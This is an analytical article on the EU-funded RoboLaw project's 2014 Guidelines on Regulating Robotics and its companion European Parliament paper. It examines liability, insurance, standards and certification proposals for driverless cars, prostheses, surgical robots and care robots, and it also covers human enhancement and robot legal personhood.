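# RoboLaw's 2014 Guidelines on Regulating Robotics

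## How the Guidelines were made and what approach they take

The *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* advise European and national lawmakers on how the law should treat robots. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers from universities in Italy, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany wrote them for RoboLaw, a research project funded largely by the European Commission, and released them on 22 September 2014. They cover four kinds of machine: driverless cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses (powered artificial limbs that respond to signals from the wearer's body) and care robots for elderly and disabled people. For each kind, they examine whether existing law is adequate or Europe needs new rules. The document is 215 pages long, according to *Policy Documents & Institutions*, PT-AI's catalogue of policy texts on robots and artificial intelligence.

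The Guidelines are easy to confuse with a shorter text from the same month, "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe" (hereafter the Parliament paper). Erica Palmerini, who coordinated RoboLaw, and Andrea Bertolini, her colleague in private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, wrote the shorter text for a workshop of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 24 September. It appears in the workshop volume by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming issues of EU law*. The Parliament paper cites the Guidelines and shares much of their reasoning, but Palmerini and Bertolini alone are responsible for its content.

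### The project

RoboLaw's questions first came up in DustBot, an earlier project in which engineers and lawyers worked together on autonomous robots in urban settings. They asked where such a robot falls under the highway code, whether it needs insurance and type approval, and who is liable if it causes damage. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna promised in its Italian presentation of RoboLaw that the new project would answer these questions. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the demand for a legal framework came from researchers and manufacturers who could not judge the risks and duties attached to their own work, so the request came from people whom the rules would bind.

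The project ran from 1 March 2012 to 31 May 2014, three months longer than the 24 months given in *Project Description*, a web page by its partner in Munich, Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU). It cost €1,908,342, of which the Commission paid €1,497,966, according to *ROBOLAW*, a copy of the EU's funding record. Sant'Anna led the work and received €659,366. Tilburg University's institute for law and technology received €454,600 and did much of the mapping of existing law. The University of Reading, whose engineers experiment with implants, studied human enhancement, while philosophers at LMU and Humboldt University in Berlin worked on the ethics.

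The consortium first planned the Guidelines as a "White Paper on Regulating Robotics", and LMU's *Other members of consortium* still uses that title. They became deliverable D6.2 and drew on the project's other deliverables: a survey of existing law, a taxonomy of robots, a report on human enhancement and a method for ethical analysis. D6.3, a journal article drawing general lessons, followed. Marini's *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2015), an Italian legal commentary, dates the adoption of the Guidelines to May 2014, the month the project formally ended, but the published document is dated September.

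Outsiders gave their views at three meetings, in Reading on 25 June 2013, Munich on 29 October 2013 and Pisa on 15 January 2014. The Munich meeting included insurers, car companies, trade unions, surgeons who operate with robots and "cyborg associations". The organisers also sent online questionnaires to a wider range of people, including care-givers' groups and the military. They say they used input from the meetings in the recommendations, but the final report contains no example of a proposal that changed as a result.

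### Four chapters on four machines

The Guidelines open with an introduction on the relationship between robotics and regulation, then give each machine its own chapter. Bertolini described the layout a month after publication in *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub. In each chapter, engineers first explain how the technology works and what hinders its progress. An ethical analysis follows, then a legal analysis of how current rules would affect the technology and whether those effects are desirable. The chapter ends with recommendations that a legislature could turn into rules for that machine.

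Tilburg wrote the chapter on cars, Sant'Anna and Munich wrote the one on surgical robots, and Sant'Anna alone wrote the other two. Footnotes in the Parliament paper credit Maurice Schellekens with the text on self-driving cars, and Pericle Salvini, M. Controzzi and M. Cempini with the text on prostheses, to which J. Carpaneto also contributed.

Bertolini writes that the project chose these four technologies for their novelty, possible effect on society and relevance, and for a more practical reason, the expertise of its own engineers. It left out drones and military robots for that last reason, although he expected drones to change many aspects of daily life and saw complex political implications in military robots. The selection therefore partly reflects who was in the consortium, and the omission of drones in particular does not mean that the project considered them harmless.

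Three of the four machines are for healthcare. The EU has powers in public health, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to healthcare, so European action there had an obvious legal basis. There was also an economic reason, for which the Parliament paper relies on a 2013 McKinsey Global Institute forecast. It estimated that advanced robotics could have an impact of $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year by 2025, including $800 billion to $2.6 trillion from longer and better lives. These ranges are so wide that the forecast supports little more than the view that robots would matter.

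### No definition and no single code

The Guidelines decline to define "robot". Bertolini argues that the word comes from science fiction and has no technical meaning in engineering or law. The Parliament paper rejects the usual definitions. A dictionary definition based on human likeness leaves out robot vacuum cleaners and industrial arms. A definition based on autonomy also fails, because some robots work under direct human control, while a cash dispenser operates unattended and nobody calls it a robot.

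In place of a definition, the project located each robot along five dimensions, which Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, the published form of D6.3, set out as follows:

- *nature*: the material in which the robot exists, which may be mechanical, biological or purely virtual, as with software "bots";
- *autonomy*: its independence from human control, from full autonomy down to remote operation;
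- *task*: the application or service it provides;
- *operative environment*: the context in which people use it;
- *human-robot interaction*: the relationship it has with human beings.

Marini counts six categories in the Guidelines, the last being for features that cannot be considered apart from the other five.

Leenes and colleagues concede that the dimensions help to sort robots but do not define what a robot is. The project still repeatedly needed a definition. Its survey of existing law used a working one (constructed systems that show physical and mental agency without being biologically alive). The 2017 article settles on the ability to execute a program, and accepts that this includes an ordinary traffic light. Such loose definitions are tolerable as long as no legal consequence depends on the word "robot". But legal consequences can depend on narrower terms. Bertolini insists that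 driverless vehicles will stay off the roads until lawmakers define them and amend traffic codes accordingly.

If the word "robot" doesn't describe a coherent class of machines, a single statute for all robots makes little sense. The final report concludes that the field is too broad for a general *lex robotica*, and also too broad to say that existing law suffices across the board. Some machines may need new, finely tailored rules, but sensibly adapting current law will be enough for many others. The Parliament paper more bluntly dismisses the search for "the laws of robots" as "a mere science fiction exercise".

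### The functional approach

The Guidelines base the case for regulation on a robot's effects rather than on a definition of "robot". Under what they call the functional approach, lawmakers consider how a robot will affect people, their fundamental rights and the market, and what incentives current law creates for those who make and use it. Technical traits such as autonomy or the ability to learn do not justify new rules by themselves.

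The Parliament paper illustrates this with two machines that both run unattended, a robotic vacuum cleaner and a driverless car. That trait is almost irrelevant in the vacuum cleaner. It matters in the car, which moves through traffic among other people and could also reduce accidents, give children and disabled people new mobility and change the design of cities. Conversely, driverless cars and prosthetic limbs have almost nothing in common technically, yet both raise the question of who pays when the device malfunctions. The paper still recommends different answers for them because the two markets differ so much in size.

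Other factors on the paper's list are market failures, effects on competition, novelty, short-term and long-term uses, and "dual use", meaning civilian technology with military applications. The list guides what lawmakers consider but doesn't weight the factors, so two lawmakers could apply it in good faith to the same robot and disagree.

The functional approach also changes how one thinks about legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in one's own name. Humans and companies have this status, which lets companies own property and make contracts. RoboLaw's survey found that none of the jurisdictions it studied granted legal personhood to robots. The survey concluded that legislatures could do so in theory, but they would have to work out how a robot would register, hold property and be represented in court. On the functional view, a robot could receive the status without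 resembling a person if this solved a practical problem, as it does for corporations. The Parliament paper raises the possibility of legal personhood for care robots.

### The argument for rules that favour innovation

Bertolini begins by arguing that existing law regulates robots from the moment they exist, so the choice is between the rules they have and better ones. He compares robots to a newly invented time machine whose first traveller fails to return. The traveller's spouse can sue the inventors that same day, and a judge will have to decide the claim under some existing rule, because a court may not refuse to rule on the ground that the law is silent. This part of the argument is sound, and the project's survey supports it. The survey found no robot-specific law in the countries it examined, but rules on machinery, product safety, data protection and waste disposal already applied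 to robots.

A legislature that does nothing therefore leaves those rules and their effects in place. The Guidelines treat product liability as the most worrying of them. Under this rule, a producer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody can show that the producer was at fault. Directive 85/374/EEC, which governed product liability in the EU in 2014, defined a product as defective if it lacked the safety that people could legitimately expect. The injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The rule is meant to push producers to invest in safety and to make compensation easier to obtain, but Bertolini doubts that it does either very well. He also fears a "technology-chilling effect", in which a company that cannot predict its liability for a new kind of machine may delay the machine or never build it. He remarks that opponents of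 robots would often do better to block new legislation than to ask for it.

There is little evidence for the chilling effect. It follows from plausible assumptions about how companies respond to uncertain costs, but the final report calls it only "a distinct possibility" for automated cars. Leenes and colleagues, including Palmerini and Bertolini, wrote in 2017 that civil liability regimes "have coped with many technological advances quite satisfactorily". The main empirical evidence comes from aviation. After the United States shielded aircraft makers from some lawsuits, accidents did not increase and, according to the Parliament paper, an industry close to collapse prospered again. The statute, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, is narrower than the paper's phrase "commercial aircrafts" suggests. It covers small aircraft outside scheduled passenger service and generally bars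 claims only once an aircraft or part is more than 18 years old. The case gives some reason to think that a limited exemption need not make products more dangerous, but it is weak evidence about a new technology with no safety record.

The Parliament paper then argues that if strict rules raise costs in Europe, companies elsewhere will develop the robot anyway and drive European firms out of the market. Europe would end up importing robots built to foreign standards and values, which would defeat the purpose of the strict rules. The paper names China and South Korea as countries already acting; South Korea had passed an act to promote intelligent robots in 2008. The act shows that other states were competing for the industry. The paper's claim that European rules would drive development there is a prediction, and it fits some rules better than others. A restriction on research or manufacture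 in Europe burdens only European firms, but a safety standard that every product must meet before sale also binds importers, and Bertolini himself proposes binding standards of that kind.

The Guidelines reserve favourable treatment for robots that help people to exercise fundamental rights, and they can cite legal texts in support. The EU Charter protects the independence of elderly people and people with disabilities, and Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits states to promote research into assistive technologies. *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights* (Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2013), an article from within the project, suggests that elderly and disabled people may have strong claims to use such robots, and that governments may have some corresponding duty to foster them. The duty to promote research is in the Convention's wording,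 but the Guidelines' claim that it calls for gentler liability rules is an interpretation. A state could meet the same duty with research grants instead.

Rights also set limits. Care robots can intrude on privacy, and a prosthesis linked to the nervous system affects bodily integrity. Palmerini, who wrote the Parliament paper's chapter on fundamental rights, argues that if careful design and information for users cannot prevent such harm, the responsible course is not to produce the robot, and that a ban or moratorium could back this up. Marini nevertheless sees the EU institutions' fear that law will slow research as an ostrich policy, because it considers only the benefits of a technology. This criticism is only partly fair to the Guidelines, which include ethical analysis in every chapter, but their argument about liability does lean in that direction.

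The project placed both sides of this position within an EU policy called responsible research and innovation (RRI). RRI requires that a technology be ethically acceptable and answer a social need, and that people from different disciplines and affected groups take part in judging it. The project also used RRI to address a problem of timing: regulators at first know too little about a technology's effects to control it well, and by the time they know more, intervention has become expensive or impossible. The final report accepts that early regulation happens partly "in the dark" and recommends RRI as a way to do it.

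### Binding law, technical standards and soft law

Statutes change slowly and mostly apply within national borders, while robotics research moves quickly and crosses them. In the Parliament paper, Palmerini therefore gives a large role to technical standards and soft law, which are more flexible. Technical standards are detailed specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European standards organisations, which can update them without waiting for a parliament. Soft law consists of codes of conduct, guidelines and similar texts that guide behaviour but are not legally binding.

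Koops and colleagues explain that market pressure may still enforce a voluntary code, because customers and business partners treat compliance as a sign of quality. Technical standards can also gain legal weight when courts refer to them, for instance in deciding whether a producer took enough care.

Palmerini spends more space on her doubts about soft law than on its merits. A code that must suit many legal systems tends either to stay vague or to cover only technical safety and leave out the ethical questions. Because compliance is voluntary, nobody can count on it, and the manufacturers who asked for legal certainty do not get it. Standards also raise a problem of legitimacy, since they let largely private bodies make rules, and those bodies may not put constitutional values ahead of their own interests. An ISO standard can specify how to make a robot safe, but it is not meant to determine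 whether the robot respects its user's dignity or privacy.

She proposes a mix of voluntary and binding rules, coordinated at European level. This could include a voluntary code modelled on the one the Commission recommended for nanotechnology research in 2008. Robots built to this code would count as safe and ethically acceptable, and therefore as fit for the European market. The proposal is slightly at odds with her own criticism of soft law, because a code that in effect determines which products are acceptable needs the precision and democratic backing that she says it lacks. She concludes that the EU may need binding rules on liability, privacy, safety standards and the qualifications of people who work with robots.

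## Driverless cars and robotic prostheses

In the Parliament paper, Bertolini proposes separating the two aims of product liability, safety and compensation, for both driverless cars and prostheses. Detailed technical standards would make the product safe, and a different mechanism would compensate victims.

The Guidelines on Regulating Robotics argue that product liability does not substantially improve safety. They add that lawsuits over a faulty design are so complex that much of the money goes on litigation, and that some victims never sue because they cannot tell whether they would win. They give no figures for either claim.

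### Standards, exemptions, caps and funds

Under Bertolini's plan, the European standards organisations would write safety requirements for one class of product at a time, such as upper-limb prostheses or exoskeletons, and update them often. A binding law would require producers to meet these requirements before selling a product. EU safety law in 2014 was much broader. By his account, one directive covered everything from pacemakers to robotic limbs, and another covered both exoskeletons and surgical gloves. A producer that complied could sell its product, but anyone it injured could still sue. Neither ISO nor the European bodies had yet written a standard for robotic prostheses.

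If standards ensured safety, lawmakers could choose among three ways of changing the rules on compensation. One, a liability exemption, stops victims from suing the producer, usually on condition that the product met the standards. The producer then knows its costs when it designs the product. Bertolini also expects competition to keep quality high, because a firm with a bad reputation loses customers. But an exemption leaves the victim without compensation unless some other source pays.

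A liability cap limits the award but doesn't make claiming easier, because the victim must still sue and prove the case. The cap has to be low enough to give the producer some certainty, but if it is too low, badly injured people bear part of their own loss. The Product Liability Directive already allowed member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million ECU (the unit that became the euro).

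A no-fault scheme pays victims from a fund once they show that it covers their kind of accident. They do not have to prove fault or even a defect. Payment is quicker and more certain than in court, though usually lower. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme, and Sweden and France have narrower ones. The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else pays for the consequences. Bertolini would counter it with safety standards, administrative fines and criminal law.

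### Why liability might delay driverless cars

When a car drives itself, an accident is less likely to be the occupant's fault and more likely to be traced to the manufacturer. Maurice Schellekens, who wrote the Guidelines' text on cars, worked out the consequences in a later article funded by RoboLaw, *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015). Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Much depends on how courts would apply that test to a product that nobody is used to.

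Automated cars could cause fewer and less severe accidents than human drivers overall but still hit some pedestrians whom an attentive driver would have avoided. Society would gain from allowing such cars on the road, but a court dealing with one of those pedestrians may ask only whether a good driver would have avoided the accident. The comparison of overall accident statistics is abstract, and the data for it exist only after large-scale use. Manufacturers who expect the stricter test will wait until their cars match the best human drivers, a delay Schellekens calls the chilling effect. Warnings to customers would not help much, because the Dutch Supreme Court held in 2004, in a case about an airport, that a warning is an adequate safeguard only if people are likely to act on it.

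The reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence that manufacturers were waiting is thin. Schellekens cites his own unpublished report of the project's Munich meeting. A representative of a major car manufacturer said there that the company would accept complete liability when necessary, so liability would not have stopped every firm. Schellekens also attributes part of the delay to fear of bad publicity, which no insurance scheme would remove.

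The chapter's ethical analysis concluded that safety is important but not the only value at stake, and may sometimes not be the most important. The final report on CORDIS lists the other values as the aesthetic of driving, comfort, freedom, privacy and equality, and accepts that societies may sometimes put these first. Safety is also hard to reduce to one number. Schellekens points out that total insurance payouts could fall while the remaining accidents become more severe, and he wants a public debate about which accidents society would accept. The outcome of that debate would also affect liability, since the Directive's test depends on what people may legitimately expect.

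Bertolini is more confident about the benefits. He cites an estimate that human error causes 97% of accidents and infers that automation could greatly reduce road deaths. The estimate does not show how many of those accidents automated cars would avoid, because they also introduce new errors, for example when a sensor works badly in low light.

### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Both authors would use compulsory insurance to pay victims, and they consider the same two kinds of insurance. Both also want a solution for the whole EU so that people can drive their cars across borders.

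With third-party insurance, the owner insures against harm to other people. Germany already makes the holder of a vehicle liable for harm from its operation, whoever was driving. Applied to automated cars, this rule avoids arguments about whether the person or the machine was in control. But its coverage is incomplete. The equivalent Dutch rule does not apply to damage to another motor vehicle or the people in it. A holder who is injured in his own car may be able to claim only from the manufacturer, which brings back the chilling effect of liability on manufacturers.

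With first-party insurance on the Swedish model, people travelling in a car claim on that car's insurance, and pedestrians and cyclists claim on the insurance of the car involved in the accident. Nobody has to establish liability. Swedish victims may still sue, but hardly ever do because claiming is so much easier. The drawback is higher cost, because people make more claims when claiming is easier, and motor insurers in other countries would have to cover much of the harm that Sweden's social insurance pays for. If another country adopted the model for automated cars alone, their owners could pay higher premiums for cars that are supposed to be safer. Schellekens still finds strong arguments for the model, and the final report says it deserves "serious consideration" as an addition to third-party insurance or a replacement for it. Bertolini does not choose between the two and thinks ease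 of implementation might decide the matter.

There is disagreement about what should happen after the insurer has paid. According to the final report, the Guidelines' chapter on cars called for insurance to reduce the chilling effect while product liability continued to encourage manufacturers to build safe vehicles. In his article, Schellekens does this by letting the insurer recover its money from the manufacturer. An insurer benefits from fewer accidents, so it has reason to pursue the makers of bad cars and to leave alone a careful manufacturer that had bad luck. He admits that some insurers would sue careful manufacturers anyway, and that insurers in an uncompetitive market can raise premiums instead and then have less interest in preventing accidents.

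In the Parliament paper, Bertolini objects that the manufacturer would face the same claim from a different claimant, so the chilling effect would remain almost as strong. He suggests exempting the manufacturer whenever an independent body has certified that the vehicle met the technical standards. He would also combine first-party insurance with an exemption.

Schellekens had the better argument at the time, because the exemption depended on standards that did not exist. In February 2015 the British government chose a code of practice for testing automated cars, reasoning that certification rules would take too long and be too difficult to write. Under an exemption based on vague standards, little except reputation would discourage a manufacturer from selling an unsafe car. Bertolini continued to see existing law as an obstacle. In *Grounding the case for a European approach* (2020), he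 and Massimo Riccaboni argued that it delays innovation and proposed naming a single responsible party in advance.

### A fund for accidents with prostheses

The maker of a prosthetic hand cannot easily predict what a fault will cost, because the wearer uses the hand for everything. Bertolini mentions Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian who had lost both arms and wore two prostheses, one controlled by signals from his nervous system. The authorities allowed him to drive a specially adapted car, and he died after a crash in 2010. Bertolini uses the case to show what a court would have to find out if somebody claimed that a prosthesis had caused the crash, though he does not suggest that one did.

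Such a risk is also hard to insure. Far fewer people need a robotic limb than a car, so an insurer would have little data for setting premiums and few customers to spread a large claim across. Bertolini therefore prefers a no-fault fund, run or at least subsidised by the state, to first-party insurance. The fund would cover every accident involving the use of a prosthesis, unless somebody caused the accident intentionally or it had a completely unrelated cause. Producers would pay into the fund through a tax or a percentage of the device's price, and states could contribute as part of their welfare policy. In return, the wearer could not sue the producer of a certified device.

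In a hypothetical example, a company sells 1,000 prosthetic hands a year at €20,000 each, and a design fault occasionally makes a hand open without warning. One wearer drops a cup worth €10. Another loses her grip on a steering wheel, and the crash causes €600,000 in injury losses to her and another driver. The fund charges producers 5% of each hand's price and pays 80% of each loss.

| | Dropped cup | Lost steering wheel |
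|---|---|---|
| Loss | €10 | €600,000 |
| Product liability | Nothing, because the Directive did not cover property damage below 500 ECU | €600,000 from the producer if the victims prove the defect and that it caused the crash; otherwise nothing |
| No-fault fund | €8, if the fund accepts such small claims | €480,000 without proof of a defect |

The crash victims receive less from the fund than from a successful lawsuit, but they do not have to prove that the hand failed rather than that the driver let go. The producer's costs become predictable, because it pays the fund €1,000 for each hand sold, however many crashes occur. Under product liability, one such crash a year costs the producer €600 a hand and five cost €3,000, or 15% of the price, and it cannot know how many of its customers will drive.

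However, the fund would then bear the uncertainty. Five crashes would cost it €2.4 million against an income of €1 million, and taxpayers or a higher levy would have to make up the difference. The fund would still have to investigate some accidents to exclude those with an unrelated cause. Bertolini also does not explain how the fund would fit with the compulsory motor insurance that would normally pay the other driver.

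Bertolini's legal argument for treating prostheses differently from other products is based on Article 4 of the UN disability convention, which the EU ratified in December 2010. The article commits states to promote both research and the availability of assistive technologies, "giving priority to technologies at an affordable cost". He concludes that more lenient liability rules for producers of prostheses would not be arbitrary, and that the article may even require them.

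The article also gives reasons for caution about the fund. A levy on the price makes the device less affordable unless the state pays instead. People with prostheses would lose a right to sue that buyers of other products keep, even though the article prohibits discrimination on the basis of disability. The fund compensates them for that loss only if its awards are adequate.

### The evidence from small aircraft

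Bertolini's evidence for exemptions is the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA), the American law with the 18-year limit. The case suggests that liability can damage an industry. According to the trade publication AIN (2024), American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 and only 1,300 in 1993, and most observers named product liability as one of the main causes. Before the law, manufacturers could be sued over any of the many old aircraft still flying. Cessna, Beech and Piper returned to making small aircraft soon after it passed.

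Bertolini writes that accidents did not increase. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), which is in his reference list, found that they fell. Tabarrok gives the reduction as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Their 2008 working paper had put it at about 11%. For that paper, they followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft and compared those above and below the age limit before and after 1994. They found no such fall when they tested an imaginary law passed in 1987. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 also found a fall, but it was not statistically significant.

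The reduction came from pilots and owners taking more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. They flew much less at night, retired old aircraft sooner, and wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

Helland and Tabarrok's model of liability shows why the result does not carry over to new products. In the model, the manufacturer and the owner split the loss from an accident, and each takes extra precautions only as long as they cost less than they save on that party's share. A full exemption leaves the whole loss to the owner. The owner then takes more care, but liability no longer gives the manufacturer any reason to spend on safety, so accidents could rise or fall overall. Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the owners' response to GARA because the aircraft were at least 18 years old and the manufacturers could do little to change them.

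Bertolini would exempt producers from liability while they are still designing the product. Standards and reputation would then have to replace the lost incentive, and GARA provides no evidence that they would. Robot users also could not respond as the pilots did. A passenger in a driverless car has little control over an accident, and someone with a faulty prosthetic hand can reduce the risk mainly by using it less, which defeats its purpose. The European Directive already ended a producer's liability ten years after it put a product on the market, so a European copy of GARA, with its 18-year limit, would have given manufacturers no new protection.

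### Who should write the standards

The proposal therefore depends heavily on the standards. Bertolini argues that they are quick to revise and can be far more detailed than a statute. If the requirements are strict enough and reflect all the relevant science, he considers it reasonable for certification to justify an exemption or a cap.

In the same paper, Palmerini raises doubts about the legitimacy of private standard-setters, and this plan makes those doubts more serious. Ordinarily, a court can find a product unsafe even if it met the standard. With an exemption, the committee's decision would also determine whether an injured person may sue, so companies that help write the standard would have a direct financial interest in a lenient one. *Robots, standards and the law* (Fosch Villaronga and Golia, 2019) describes the relationship between private standards and public policymaking as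 one of "rivalries".

Bertolini accepts that the standards bodies must be competent, impartial and respectful of democratic values, but he does not say who would check this or what would happen if a standard proved too weak. Schellekens's approach includes a partial safeguard, since insurers could still act against a manufacturer whose cars met every formal requirement but were unsafe. Keeping some liability gives up part of the certainty Bertolini wants, but it protects the public against mistakes in the standards.

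### From restoring a limb to improving it

Technology that replaces a lost hand could eventually produce one that is stronger or more precise than a natural hand. The chapter on prostheses therefore also covers human enhancement, the use of technology to give people abilities beyond the ordinary human range. According to the final report on CORDIS, current policy choices about prostheses could affect which options remain open later.

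The usual way to regulate enhancement is to separate it from therapy, which restores health or normal functioning. Palmerini, who wrote the Parliament paper's chapter on the subject, argues that this distinction is blurred. Ideas of health, disability and normal functioning vary between cultures and change over time, and some treatments leave patients better than normal. Some deaf people refuse cochlear implants because they regard deafness as part of their identity, not a disability. Yet she does not think lawmakers can drop the distinction, because health systems and insurers use it to decide what to pay for. It also affects safety rules, since EU law was strict on medical devices but had no equivalent for devices meant only for enhancement.

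Bertolini's fund would need the same distinction between restoring and enhancing function. The disability convention justifies special treatment for a device that restores a lost function, but it offers no obvious reason to protect the maker of a robotic hand for people who want a stronger grip. A single model could serve both those people and people who have lost a hand.

Palmerini also rejects the view that enhancement is purely a matter of personal choice. If enough people enhance themselves, others may feel pressure to follow, and those who refuse or cannot afford it may face discrimination. She wants the law to protect the freedom to remain unenhanced. She criticizes the long dispute between transhumanists, who welcome enhancement, and bioconservatives, who oppose it, because neither side helps legislatures decide particular cases.

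She argues for European action partly on practical grounds. The EU has no direct power over enhancement, but different national rules would affect the internal market. A ban in one country would have little force if its citizens could travel to another for the procedure. It is also unclear whether a clinic could advertise in a country that prohibits what it offers, or whether a state could turn away an EU citizen whose enhancement is illegal there.

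She recommends a public debate, publicly funded research and clear European guidelines. The final report also says that experts alone should not decide, and that only democratic debate can produce acceptable policies. Neither text specifies which enhancements the guidelines should allow or forbid.

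## Surgical robots, care robots and legal personhood

The Guidelines' chapter on surgery uses the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, as its model. The surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments that the robot's arms hold inside the patient, usually through small incisions. The legal difficulties arise because a hospital supplies the machine, a surgeon controls it, and normally neither the hospital nor the patient can read the data it records. They have little to do with autonomy, since the robot makes no decisions of its own.

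### Training the surgeon

The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices allowed strict checks on the safety and performance of surgical robots. According to the final report on CORDIS, the directive "completely ignores" the surgeon's training and ability to operate with one. Doctors the project interviewed raised the same problem. In the Parliament paper, Bertolini writes that any doctor, with or without previous experience, could operate with a robot if the hospital had one.

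American patients had already filed many lawsuits accusing Intuitive Surgical of not training surgeons properly. The company and the US Department of Defense then chose ten research institutions and hospitals to develop a common training protocol.

The Guidelines recommend a European certificate for surgeons who want to operate with robots. Medical faculties or university hospitals would run the training course, which would combine lectures, simulator practice and participation in real operations, and end with an exam. Surgeons would have to attend further courses to renew the certificate, and could extend it to more advanced devices. Bertolini adds that a shared qualification would make it easier for surgeons to work in other member states.

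Stephen Pettitt died after robot-assisted heart surgery in early 2015. According to Counsel's *Robotics the future of surgery*, the inquest heard that the lead surgeon had practised only on a simulator, observed four relevant operations and received no one-to-one training. The operation was the first of its kind in the UK, and the coroner found that no relevant guidelines existed. The proposed certificate would have required more preparation than the surgeon had. It might still not have been enough, because Bertolini describes a qualification for a type of machine and this surgeon was also attempting a new procedure.

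The recommendation has become more important as robotic surgery has spread. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) reports more than 2.68 million robot-assisted operations worldwide in 2024.

### Whom an injured patient can sue

Bertolini wants surgeons to be liable only for negligence, so that a judge can consider everything that affected the surgeon's performance in that operation. He also wants one standard for the whole EU. A surgeon may one day operate remotely on a patient in another country, and without a common standard a court would first have to decide which country's law applies. Isabella Aprea's account of the individual machines in *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* mentions a further recommendation that technical assistants in the operating room should not be liable for harm that results solely from the surgeon's misjudgement.

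Product liability, unlike negligence, does not require proof of fault, so a patient who would struggle to prove negligence may sue the manufacturer even when the surgeon made the mistake. Bertolini fears that if such lawsuits became common, they would keep new companies out of a market that had only a few manufacturers worldwide.

His tentative solution is to limit the patient's right to sue the manufacturer. The patient could still sue the surgeon for malpractice and the hospital for a robot malfunction, because the hospital chose to use the robot. If the robot had indeed malfunctioned, the hospital could recover its money from the manufacturer.

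This would spare the patient a dispute with a specialised foreign company, and the hospital can better judge whether the machine was at fault. But Bertolini's own objection to letting motor insurers sue carmakers applies equally to hospitals. The plan would filter out weak claims against manufacturers, which is useful, but manufacturers would still be liable for real defects. It also gives the hospital a new risk, and Bertolini does not say whether the hospital would have to pay even if it had bought, maintained and used the robot with proper care.

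Any of these claims needs evidence. The da Vinci system can record every command it receives during an operation and all the data it acquires. Bertolini recommends a rule entitling patients to this information on simple request. The rule would cost little and would help innocent surgeons and manufacturers as much as patients. It would not settle every case, since a log can show that an instrument moved without a command but not whether a competent surgeon would have given the recorded commands.

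### Care robots and the problem of proof

A care robot might bring food or medicine, help with bathing or remind somebody to take a pill. Bertolini's example is Robot-ERA, an EU-funded project that developed three robots to work together. One went out to shop, one moved goods around the apartment building, and one helped the person at home. In an emergency, a medical centre could control the home robot remotely.

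The Guidelines' ethical analysis addresses the fear that care robots will harm their users' dignity, isolate them or make them dependent on technology. Aprea adds that people who lose human contact may also lose control over their lives and become objects to be managed. Privacy is a concern for relatives too, because a robot may record them when they visit or call. Whether a robot isolates its user depends largely on whether it gives human carers more time or replaces them. Families and care providers make that choice partly on cost, and product safety rules do not influence it.

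It was also unclear which safety rules applied to care robots. Aprea reports that the medical devices directive could cover a robot that monitors a patient's health, but not a companion robot that reminds its user to take prescribed medicine. However, ISO had recently adopted a standard for personal care robots.

If a care robot injures somebody, the victim has to prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive. That is difficult when the robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings and on earlier interactions with several people. Even if the victim succeeds, the producer may escape liability through the "development risk" defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the producer put the product on the market. Bertolini expects this defence to protect producers of care robots because they cannot foresee every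 situation in which the robots will act.

He probably overstates the danger. The defence depends on what science could have discovered, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that this includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A producer that failed to test its robot with confused or frightened users would not qualify for the defence. His concern is still a useful corrective to his argument about prostheses, which presents the same Directive as too harsh on producers, because here the Directive may be too lenient.

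To make proof easier, he suggests that care robots carry black boxes, like those on aircraft, to record their inputs and interactions, the data they registered and the choices they made. This extends the proposal for surgery to a much more private setting. An operation lasts a few hours and the hospital documents it anyway, whereas a care robot may be present every day while somebody dresses and bathes. The Parliament paper doesn't limit how long the recordings should last or who may see them, although elsewhere it treats data protection as a major concern in healthcare. Keeping only the minutes around an accident would reduce the intrusion, but might lose the earlier interactions that explain the robot's behaviour.

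Uncertainty about the producer's liability would also lead users to buy insurance, both for their own injuries and for harm to others. Bertolini considers this undesirable when the users are elderly or disabled and need protection themselves. He mentions a no-fault scheme as an alternative but declines to choose, because the range of possible robots was still too wide.

Bertolini also proposes that long-term care insurance, which covers help with tasks such as dressing and bathing, should pay to buy or lease a care robot. Tax relief would encourage people to take out a policy while they are young enough to spread the cost. He argues that the plan could prevent unnecessary hospital stays and relieve institutional care, which he considers financially unsustainable. He also cites the UN disability convention, including Article 19 on independent living. The plan would do little for people who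 already needed care in 2014. An insurer might also prefer a robot to a more expensive human carer, so the policy would have to leave that choice to the insured person to support independence.

### Personhood based on what a robot is

RoboLaw's legal survey found no jurisdiction that gave robots legal personhood. Its case studies came from Italy, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, the United States, Japan and China, where the law treated robots as "mere tools" and attributed their actions to human beings. The survey considered personhood because a care robot may need to buy groceries or a bus ticket, and it would be convenient if the robot could make the contract itself. Programmers could give a robot a clear way of expressing an intention to buy, but the survey left open whether a robot could ever handle contracts that require the parties to act reasonably and fairly.

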